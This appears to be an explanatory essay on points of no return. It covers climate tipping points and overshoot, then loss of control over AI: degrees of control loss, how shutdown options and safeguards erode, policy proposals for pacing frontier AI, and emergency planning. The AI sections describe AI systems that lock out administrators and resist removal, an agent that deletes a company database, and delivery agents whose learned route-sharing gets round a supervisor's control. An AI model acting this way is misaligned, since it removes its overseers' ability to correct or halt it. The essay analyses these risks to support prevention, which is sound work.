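In another of the paper's models, a dirty and a clean technology compete, and each gets cheaper the more of it people have produced. Without a subsidy, the technology with the head start drives out the other. A subsidy that halves the clean technology's costs can overcome a moderate lead by the dirty technology but not a large lead. The economy is in an abyss when use of the dirty technology is still below the acceptable limit but its lead is already too large for the available subsidy to overcome. A larger subsidy might still change the outcome.

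Heitzig and colleagues chose their examples for simplicity, so the numbers don't describe real farms or energy markets. The classification is still useful for asking whether a policy leads to a shelter or only keeps the system in a lake.

### Why cooling may not bring the ice back

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks push it into a different state. For example, as the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. For climate systems, researchers usually express the threshold as a level of global warming above pre-industrial temperatures.

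Wunderling, Winkelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades*, model such a system with an equation that, for a system on its own, is

$$\tau\,\dot x = x - x^3 + 0.385\,\frac{T}{T_c}.$$

Here $x$ is about −1 when the system is intact and about +1 when it has tipped, $T$ is the warming, $T_c$ is the threshold, and $\tau$ sets how fast the system changes. The term $x - x^3$ pulls a slightly damaged system back towards −1, but never more strongly than 0.385. When $T$ exceeds $T_c$, the push from warming exceeds this limit, and the intact state no longer exists.

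Once the system has tipped, the same term holds it near +1. It would recover only if the last term fell below −0.385, which requires $T$ to be below $-T_c$. A system with a threshold of 1.5 °C would therefore recover only if the Earth became more than 1.5 °C colder than before industrialisation. The exact symmetry is a feature of this simple equation, but some real systems may behave similarly. In their review *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*, Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026) report that regrowing the ice in East Antarctica's marine basins would require cooling far below pre-industrial levels.

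Global Tipping Points (2023), an international scientific assessment, argues that the main goal of policy on tipping points should be to prevent them all. It distinguishes realised change, which people can already observe, from committed change, which will follow even if it isn't visible yet. It treats a system as committed to change once it crosses its threshold. That is right if the warming persists, but a system that changes slowly may survive if the warming reverses soon enough.

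### How far and for how long

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out when this happens. Let $p$ be the amount by which warming exceeds the threshold, and let $y$ measure how far the system has moved towards the new state, with $y = 0$ at the point where the old state disappears. Near the threshold,

$$\dot y = a\,(p + \kappa y^2),$$

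where $a$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants. Below the threshold, $p$ is negative and the system has two balance points, at $y = \pm\sqrt{-p/\kappa}$. The negative one is the intact state. The positive one is the point of no return for a system left at that temperature, because beyond it the system runs away even though warming is below the threshold. Above the threshold there is no balance point, and $y$ keeps rising, but it takes time to get far.

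Suppose the excess rises and falls as $p = R - ct^2$. Its peak is $R$, and it stays positive for a time $t_e = 2\sqrt{R/c}$. The borderline case is a straight path, $y = bt$. Substituting this into the equation gives $b = aR$ and $\kappa b^2 = c$. The path follows the intact state on the way in and the point of no return on the way out, so any larger excess would tip the system. Eliminating $b$ and $c$ gives

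$$R\,t_e^2 = \frac{4}{\kappa a^2}.$$

The system recovers if $R\,t_e^2$ is below this limit. The result was tested on a model of the Indian monsoon, which shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight. In the model's units, the limit was about 4.4, and $R\,t_e^2$ was 2.4 in a run that recovered and 5.3 in one that did not. The law is an approximation that holds when warming changes slowly compared with the system.

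Duration counts for more than the peak because it is squared. If a system can survive an excess of 0.1 °C for at most 100 years, it can survive 0.025 °C for up to 200 years or 0.2 °C for about 71 years. The 2026 review's example gives 25 years for 0.2 °C, which squares the excess instead of the duration. The review's risk estimates for overshoots use the same law and would need rechecking if the calculations contain this error.

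Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, used simple models of four climate systems to study what happens when warming temporarily passes a tipping threshold. One was the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. They assumed its threshold was 4 °C of warming. In one run, warming passed the threshold by 1 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C. The flow fell from 9 million to 2 million cubic metres per second and stayed weak. In another run, warming passed the threshold by 2 °C but settled after 1,150 years, and the flow recovered.

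No single warming path was best for every system. When warming peaked at 3.5 °C and settled after 350 years, the model's ice cap melted but the Amazon rainforest survived, because warming never reached the forest's threshold. When warming peaked at 5 °C and settled after 120 years, the forest died but the ice cap survived. The model results suggest that fast systems limit how high warming can safely peak, while slow systems with low thresholds limit the temperature at which it can safely settle.

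In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), study co-author Cox says the results mean it is always worth trying to slow and reverse warming. Lade, who commented on the study, feared people would misread it as permission to delay for a century. Delay would be a mistake even for the ice cap, because the outcome depends on how soon warming falls again, and a later start makes an early fall harder.

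### When the systems affect one another

The 2021 models treated each system separately. Wunderling and colleagues linked four systems: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon. Melting in Greenland, for example, adds fresh water to the North Atlantic and weakens the circulation. They ran the model about 4.5 million times, varying the thresholds, speeds, links and warming paths. Peak warming ranged from 2 to 6 °C and final warming from 0 to 2 °C, and temperatures took 100 to 1,000 years to settle. Each run covered 50,000 years so slow changes had time to finish.

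At least one system tipped in 37% of runs with a 2 °C peak and 74% of those with a 4 °C peak. The peak mattered mainly for the fast systems. Raising it from 2 °C to 4 °C increased the risk of tipping from 25% to 51% for the Atlantic circulation, but only from 14% to 16% for the Greenland ice sheet.

The final temperature mattered more than the peak. If warming peaked at 2 °C and settled at 1 °C within 100 years, the chance that at least one system tipped was 15%. If it settled at 1.5 °C or higher, the chance was above 33% for every peak and duration in the study. In many of these runs, the final temperature was above a threshold, so returning to it quickly could not prevent tipping. The overshoot itself caused as little as 9% of tipping events when warming peaked at 2.5 °C, and as much as 42% when it peaked at 4 °C.

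Overshooting the final temperature still raised the risk of tipping by 10–72% compared with warming straight to it. Wunderling and colleagues assume that all four systems have tipping points and estimate the strength of the links between them from expert judgement, so these figures can be used to compare warming paths but not as forecasts.

### The latest estimates

The 2026 review covers twelve systems. The table gives its estimates for six of them, with the range of possible thresholds in brackets.

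| System | Threshold | Time to change once it tips |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 °C (1.0–1.5) | 10 years |
| North Atlantic subpolar gyre | 1.8 °C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years |

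If warming stayed at 2 °C, there would be a roughly even chance that five of the twelve systems would tip. If it peaked at 2 °C but returned to 1.5 °C within 100 years, the number would be three, the same as if warming had never passed 1.5 °C. After a peak of 3 °C, a return within 100 years would cut the number likely to tip from eight to four. But according to the review, removing enough carbon for such a return is infeasible.

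Coral reefs have the least chance of recovery. The second Global Tipping Points report (2025), as summarised by the University of Exeter, finds that warm-water reefs are already passing their tipping point. They respond to warming within about a decade, so almost any overshoot lasts too long. According to the report, as quoted by the Mail & Guardian, warming must fall below 1.2 °C, and eventually to 1 °C, for functioning reefs to survive outside a few refuges.

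The Atlantic circulation was the 2021 paper's main example of a slow system that could survive an overshoot lasting centuries. But Wunderling and colleagues class it as fast, and the new best estimate is that its collapse would take 50 years, with a range of 15 to 300. Under the inverse-square law, a system that responds four times as fast can survive the same excess for only a quarter as long. The case for a long grace period is therefore much stronger for the ice sheets than for the circulation.

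Even for the ice sheets, the grace period helps only if people can cool the planet. Ritchie and colleagues' 2026 review estimates that people currently remove about 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, mostly through forests and land use. Returning to 1.5 °C typically requires removing 7 to 10 billion tonnes a year and cutting emissions close to zero. A return by 2100 looks feasible only if warming peaks at about 1.8 °C or less, but current policies lead to about 2.6 °C. As with the braking car, the point of no return depends on which actions are available.

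Cutting emissions both lowers the peak temperature and shortens the overshoot. Norman Steinert, who co-led the review, told CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, that the overshoot's duration is arguably even more important than its peak, but that a higher peak also makes the overshoot last longer. The review recommends keeping the peak below 2 °C, returning below 1.5 °C this century, and then cooling to about 1 °C.

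A system that never crosses a tipping point can still suffer permanent damage. Permafrost, for example, has no single global threshold. It releases more carbon with each increase in warming, and most of that carbon won't return to the soil for a very long time. Sea-level rise and extinctions would also outlast a temporary overshoot of a warming target.

### Acting without knowing where the threshold is

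The time available for recovery is hard to use if nobody knows when it began. Suppose an ice sheet can survive an excess of 0.1 °C for 200 years, and warming peaks at 1.8 °C before settling at 1.5 °C. If the threshold is 1.9 °C, warming never crosses it. If it is 1.7 °C, people have 200 years to bring warming back below it, and if it is 1.6 °C, they have about 141. If it is 1.4 °C, even a quick return to 1.5 °C will not save the ice. All four thresholds are within the estimated ranges for both Greenland and West Antarctica.

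Ritchie and colleagues' 2017 paper shows that random, weather-like disturbances can tip a system before average conditions reach the threshold, so staying just below it is not completely safe. Some systems may also tip because conditions change too quickly. In one simple model of the Atlantic circulation, certain fast overshoots were more dangerous than slower ones. Very rapid cooling could therefore pose a risk, though researchers have not established how large it is.

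Early-warning signals can help before a system crosses a threshold. As it approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement looks more like the one before. If the correlation between one year's value and the next is 0.9, about a tenth of a disturbance fades each year. At 0.95, only about a twentieth does. In a simple model of tipping points, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the distance to the threshold, so when the rate has halved, only a quarter of the distance remains. Researchers have found signs of this slowing in the Amazon and the Atlantic circulation.

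Predicting a date from the warning signal is much less reliable, because the date depends on future warming. The signal can also fail when a system lags behind the current temperature. Ice sheets lag by centuries or more, so the warning signals of such slow systems are the hardest to trust, even though these systems allow the most time for recovery.

No comparable method can show that a system has crossed its threshold but not yet tipped. A government that waits for such proof before reversing warming may act too late to prevent tipping, so it has to start before it knows whether the reversal is necessary. Acting without proof is easier to justify for emissions cuts, which reduce many risks at once, than for a costly measure that protects only one ice sheet.

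## Loss of control over AI as a state with no way back

Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for a loss that nobody could ever make good, unlike the melting of an ice sheet, after which people can still build sea walls and move cities. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He does not count a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He counts extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no possible recovery, and a dystopia that nobody can escape.

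Both definitions concern potential, meaning what could still happen, so the catastrophe can come long before its visible effects. It happens at the point of no return, such as when an asteroid becomes too close to deflect, even though daily life continues for now. In a "whimper", one of Bostrom's four types, a civilisation changes gradually but irrevocably until the things people value have disappeared, and people living early in that process might notice nothing wrong.

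### Why trial and error fails

People learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by living through many of them. Bostrom argues that this approach cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would get to use the lesson. The fact that humanity has survived so far is also little reassurance about extinction, since anyone alive to check would find that it had survived, however large the risk was.

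People can still learn from smaller events and near misses. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo while American warships dropped warning charges around them. According to Ord, firing normally required the consent of only the captain and the political officer, and both agreed. This submarine also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. On any of the other three submarines in the group, two consents would have been enough. A navy can respond to such an incident by requiring a third consent, but only if it hears about it, and this one became widely known only decades later.

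### Is losing control a dead end?

People use "loss of control over AI" to describe very different events. In the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety, it means advanced AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, the European wording covers an agent that ignores one instruction, even if its user can switch it off a moment later.

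Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research compare these definitions in their *Loss of Control Playbook* and propose three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | What happens | Example | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | An agent asked only to find the cheapest product buys it | Yes, easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal | Yes, perhaps at great cost |
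| Strict loss of control | Maximal, permanent harm | Human extinction | No |

Only strict loss has no way back. The Singapore wording also covers bounded loss, because a path that is not clear may still exist. In the infrastructure example, nobody can see at first how to get the systems back, but people then pull them offline and recover slowly. The difference matters because people who are sure that no rescue is possible may not look for one, as with the shuttle Columbia.

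Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four ended in extinction. These counts reflect which scenarios researchers have written about and don't measure how likely each outcome is.

The scheme is meant to rate both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, but it bases both ratings on the same damage estimate. It therefore can't distinguish a very damaging event that ends in a day from a less damaging one that never ends, and finding dead ends requires that distinction. The review also leaves out human disempowerment because its outcomes are so uncertain, so extinction is the only permanent outcome in the sample. Containing an event also doesn't undo it. Stix and colleagues compare containment to stopping a row of dominoes partway, which leaves the fallen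 ones on the table.

### What could take away the safe actions

Switching off an AI system can restore human control, but a shutdown can become too harmful to use. Suppose an AI system balances a country's electricity grid, and losing control of it would do 100 billion in damage. In the first year, human controllers can take over within an hour, so a shutdown costs only 100 million and is worthwhile if the chance of losing control is above 0.1%. Five years later, most of the controllers have left and a shutdown would cause blackouts costing 20 billion, so the chance must be above 20%. The switch still works, but most warnings no longer justify using it. If the blackouts would themselves be a catastrophe, the failure set includes both the blackouts and loss of control, and the country may already be in a dead end.

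*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hazard, in which people's well-being depends on a system that no one controls anymore. The paper distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it. Dependence on an AI system can lead to passive loss of control even when the system works as intended. The grid company could prevent this by keeping enough controllers trained and having them run the grid by hand from time to time.

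A shutdown can also come too late. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as a company's inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A stop command can miss that window because the warning arrives late or the organisation takes too long to decide. The safeguards they analyse include monitoring with a 30-minute delay, but an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. A better stop button would not help in that case, so the company would have to require approval before irreversible actions or slow the agent down.

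A company that offers a model only through its own service can correct, restrict or withdraw it. The company loses that control over other people's copies if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anybody with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, point out that no administrator controls every copy in an open ecosystem of agents.

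Publishing a model is irreversible, but it does not by itself create a dead end. Many models can't do great harm, and people can still defend against one that can, for instance by fixing the software it might attack. Permanence can also be an advantage, since a hospital with its own copy doesn't have to worry that the supplier will withdraw the model. But a company that first offers a model as a service can still publish it later, whereas it can't restrict access to a model it has already published. Waiting therefore has option value if tests might reveal a dangerous ability in the meantime.

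### How working safeguards wear away

Bow-tie diagrams and similar methods assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Probabilities are also hard to estimate, because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened and researchers have no agreed list of the steps that would lead to one. Carlucci and colleagues therefore used three methods that examine how people, software and rules affect one another, and applied them to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. The company's safeguards are based on those that real companies describe in public.

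One method was to look for responsibilities that were assigned to no one. In the public documents, somebody has the authority to expand a model's use inside the company, but no named person or team has the authority to reduce it. The documents also don't specify who can pause a model. Real companies may have settled these questions privately, but outsiders can't check.

Another method was to look for ways safeguards could weaken without any of them failing. Managers grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and all weaken the safeguards. Suppose dangerous code has to get past four independent checks. If each check catches 90% of it, one dangerous change in 10,000 gets through. If the catch rate of each check falls to 70%,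 81 in 10,000 get through.

A new model can cause a similar problem overnight, because the company set its monitors for the old one. The agent can also influence the standards people judge it by, because reviewers come to use its own code and tests as their baseline for what is normal. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it rather than whether the code is safe.

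Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they describe problems a company could look for rather than ones they observed. In analyzing gradual weakening, they also assume that the agent is not deliberately trying to evade the safeguards. Barrett and colleagues leave out self-improving systems and groups of agents, and say it is an open question whether their approach would work for artificial general intelligence.

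The 2026 analysis recommends that companies track how long they take to act on an alert, how many exceptions they have granted, and how much agent-written code each reviewer has to handle. These figures can show that the safety margin is shrinking before an accident happens. Some of them would help an attacker, so the full data would go to an auditor and the public would get a summary.

### Keeping one intervention that works

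Safeguards can also lose their effect because a system gets better at its job. In Han and Boyle's main example, AI agents run a delivery network. At first, a vehicle needs a new route for every trip, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. The agents then learn to save routes and share them. The supervisor can still withhold new routes, but vehicles enter the closed region using saved ones. Every agent has stayed within its role, and deliveries have become faster.

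Han and Boyle propose that at every step of a system's growth, at least one authorised intervention must still work. Let $h$ be the system's history and current state, and $J$ an intervention the supervisor is entitled to make. The highest acceptable chance that the forbidden effect still occurs is $\epsilon$, and $u$ is the least useful service that must continue. The workable interventions are

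$$\mathcal{F}_h = \{J : \text{Risk}_h(J) \le \epsilon,\ \text{Service}_h(J) \ge u\},$$

and this set must never be empty. The table applies the test with invented figures, an $\epsilon$ of 1% and a $u$ of 80%.

| Intervention | Chance that a vehicle still enters | Other deliveries that continue | Works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withhold routes, after they learn | 60% | 95% | No |
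| Refuse to send any vehicle without current permission for its region | 0.5% | 90% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | No |

The company should therefore build and test the permission check before the agents learn to get round the old control. The condition is close to the one that defines the safe set, and Han and Boyle connect it to viability theory. It is stricter in one way, because shutting everything down does not satisfy it. Whoever sets $u$ partly decides whether the system counts as under control, because if $u$ were zero, the supervisor could always meet the condition by switching everything off.

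An intervention can also work without anyone being able to show that it does. If one agent has handed another its authority to dispatch vehicles and nobody recorded this, the supervisor can't tell whether the permission check still covers every trip. Han and Boyle propose that supervisors recheck their controls before any update that might create a way around them. Their paper is a research proposal and reports no experiments. They acknowledge that a workable intervention doesn't help if the supervisor fails to choose it or carry it out in time.

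### Proposals for prevention in December 2026

Some preventive measures do not depend on how fast AI advances. Stix and colleagues recommend keeping AI systems out of some high-stakes uses and giving them only the tools and permissions a task requires. They chose these measures partly because researchers disagree about which abilities would let a model cause a loss of control.

Other proposals would slow the development of the most advanced models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a possible US law. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. The main provisions, as Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes them, are:

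- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
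- A much more capable model could not help improve later models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. It would also give a company time to reset its monitors before a new model influences the next one. But it covers only research that makes models more capable, so a company could immediately use the new model for other internal work.

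Anthropic has taken some steps before any law requires them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try a 14-day version of the wait. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend).

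These measures would gain less time than their length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. The waits add up over successive models, but research continues during each one with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the six-week training delay would gain only two or three days. Both estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Lifland belongs to, so they are not independent.

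Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote its argument that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is about a third of the shorter period.

Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

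### Preparing for an emergency

Even if prevention fails, people could still contain most of the losses of control that researchers have described in detail. A 2025 report on emergency preparedness for such events by the research institute RAND, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". This definition allows for a response, because people may be able to restore oversight before the consequences become catastrophic.

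Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction, so better alignment would not remove the danger completely. This state is a hazard rather than a dead end, but people would have to prevent a trigger for as long as it lasted, and even a small yearly risk would accumulate over time.

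For this reason, Stix and colleagues want emergency response plans that officials can easily carry out, along with close monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. In a layered defence, plans that cut the share of incidents nobody can contain from one in ten to one in fifty would avert as many permanent losses as preventing 80% of incidents.

A useful plan would have to name someone with the authority to act and provide staff who can run essential services without the AI system. It could not rely on the system it was meant to stop. If the AI handles a company's internal messages, for example, staff need another way to send the shutdown order. Governments also need a way to warn one another, and Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to identify, report and respond to critical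 safety incidents, including loss of control.

No plan helps after a strict loss of control. But responders may not know at first whether a loss is strict or bounded, and a bounded loss can become strict. They therefore have to act before they know how serious the incident is, and will sometimes shut down a harmless system.

### Driving in fog

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 km/h is not enough and that the driver has to stop. He likens Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing to 85 km/h.

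Whether slowing down is enough depends on how far the driver can see. If the driver takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs 77 m to stop from 90 km/h, 70 m from 85 km/h and 30 m from 50 km/h. Slowing to 50 km/h is therefore enough for a driver who can see 40 m ahead, but not for one who can see only 10 m. Häggström assumes a driver who can hardly see a hand in front of their face, and under that assumption he is right that slowing down is not enough.

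For AI, visibility means how far in advance tests can show that a model is becoming uncontrollable. Amodei's plan relies on outside testers and evaluators to detect this in time. Stix and colleagues warn that the point at which control is lost may be difficult to identify, especially in advance. If they are right, a modest slowdown is worth much less than it seems unless the extra time is used to develop better tests.

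Not knowing where the boundary is also weakens the case for stopping, because it may be far away. Bostrom replies that people have to act on the risk as they understand it at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but he counts the test as an existential risk because they could not rule it out at the time. Physicists could investigate that fear with calculations before the test. No comparable calculation exists for a much more capable AI model, so demanding certainty would in practice mean halting indefinitely.

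### Losing control slowly

If people lose control of AI gradually, over years, they should have many chances to notice and correct the problem. They could also gain some experience from small incidents that they would not get from a sudden catastrophe. Stix and colleagues suggest that some deviations may be early warnings of worse losses.

This is a good reason to expect some recoveries, but a gradual loss gets harder to correct with time, as it did for the electricity grid once its controllers had left. There may also be no single event that makes people act, because each new exception or lost skill is minor.

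A company can create such events deliberately. It might switch its AI system off for a day each year to see whether its staff can cope. If they can't, the company finds out while it can still hire and train people. The test becomes dangerous if the company puts it off for too long.

### The cost of a long halt

A permanent ban on advanced AI might also be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's other types of existential catastrophe include the "crunch", in which human life continues but humanity's potential for further development is permanently blocked. If reaching that potential requires advanced AI, a permanent ban would cause a crunch.

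A temporary halt is different. Ord notes that the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and ten years is less than a ten-millionth of that. Someone who gave all future generations equal weight could accept a ten-year delay for even a very small reduction in the risk of losing everything. But people alive today would miss the benefits AI could bring in those years. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

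A halt could also last longer than anyone intended. Han and Boyle argue that restarting a system should require more evidence than stopping it, which is sensible for a delivery network. But a halt in AI research might never end if it also stopped the experiments that could supply that evidence. A proposal for a halt should therefore specify which safety research would continue and what would allow development to resume. Lifland's proposal gives one condition for resuming. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would restart development but go as slowly as he could without losing the race.

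Häggström thinks Anthropic should be willing to delay or stop regardless of what its competitors do. According to Lotz, however, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader stopped and nobody followed, the world would gain at most a few months, and a company that may be less careful would take the lead. Stopping alone makes more sense if it would persuade other companies or governments to act.

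### Who would hold the new powers

A government that can block dangerous models can also block a company it dislikes. Large companies can afford outside tests and resident evaluators more easily than new ones can, and the best-known plan for requiring them comes from the head of a large company. This gives lawmakers a reason to check which models each rule would cover, though it does not make the plan wrong.

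Recent American practice partly supports this worry. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Without access to the text, outsiders can't judge whether officials are applying it fairly.

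Amodei proposes that decisions to block a model should follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements. Under this proposal, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that obeyed the federal law would remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the liability provision but considers Anthropic's safety standards inadequate. Lifland expects judgements under any such law to be disputed, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature, but prefers that to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

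Han and Boyle suggest separating the right to stop a system from the right to restart it. One body could impose a narrow restriction immediately, subject to later review. Lifting the restriction would require new evidence and approval from a second, independent body. This limits the damage from a mistaken restart, but it also lets the second body keep a newcomer out by withholding approval. A legislature could set deadlines for those decisions and make the powers expire unless it votes to renew them.
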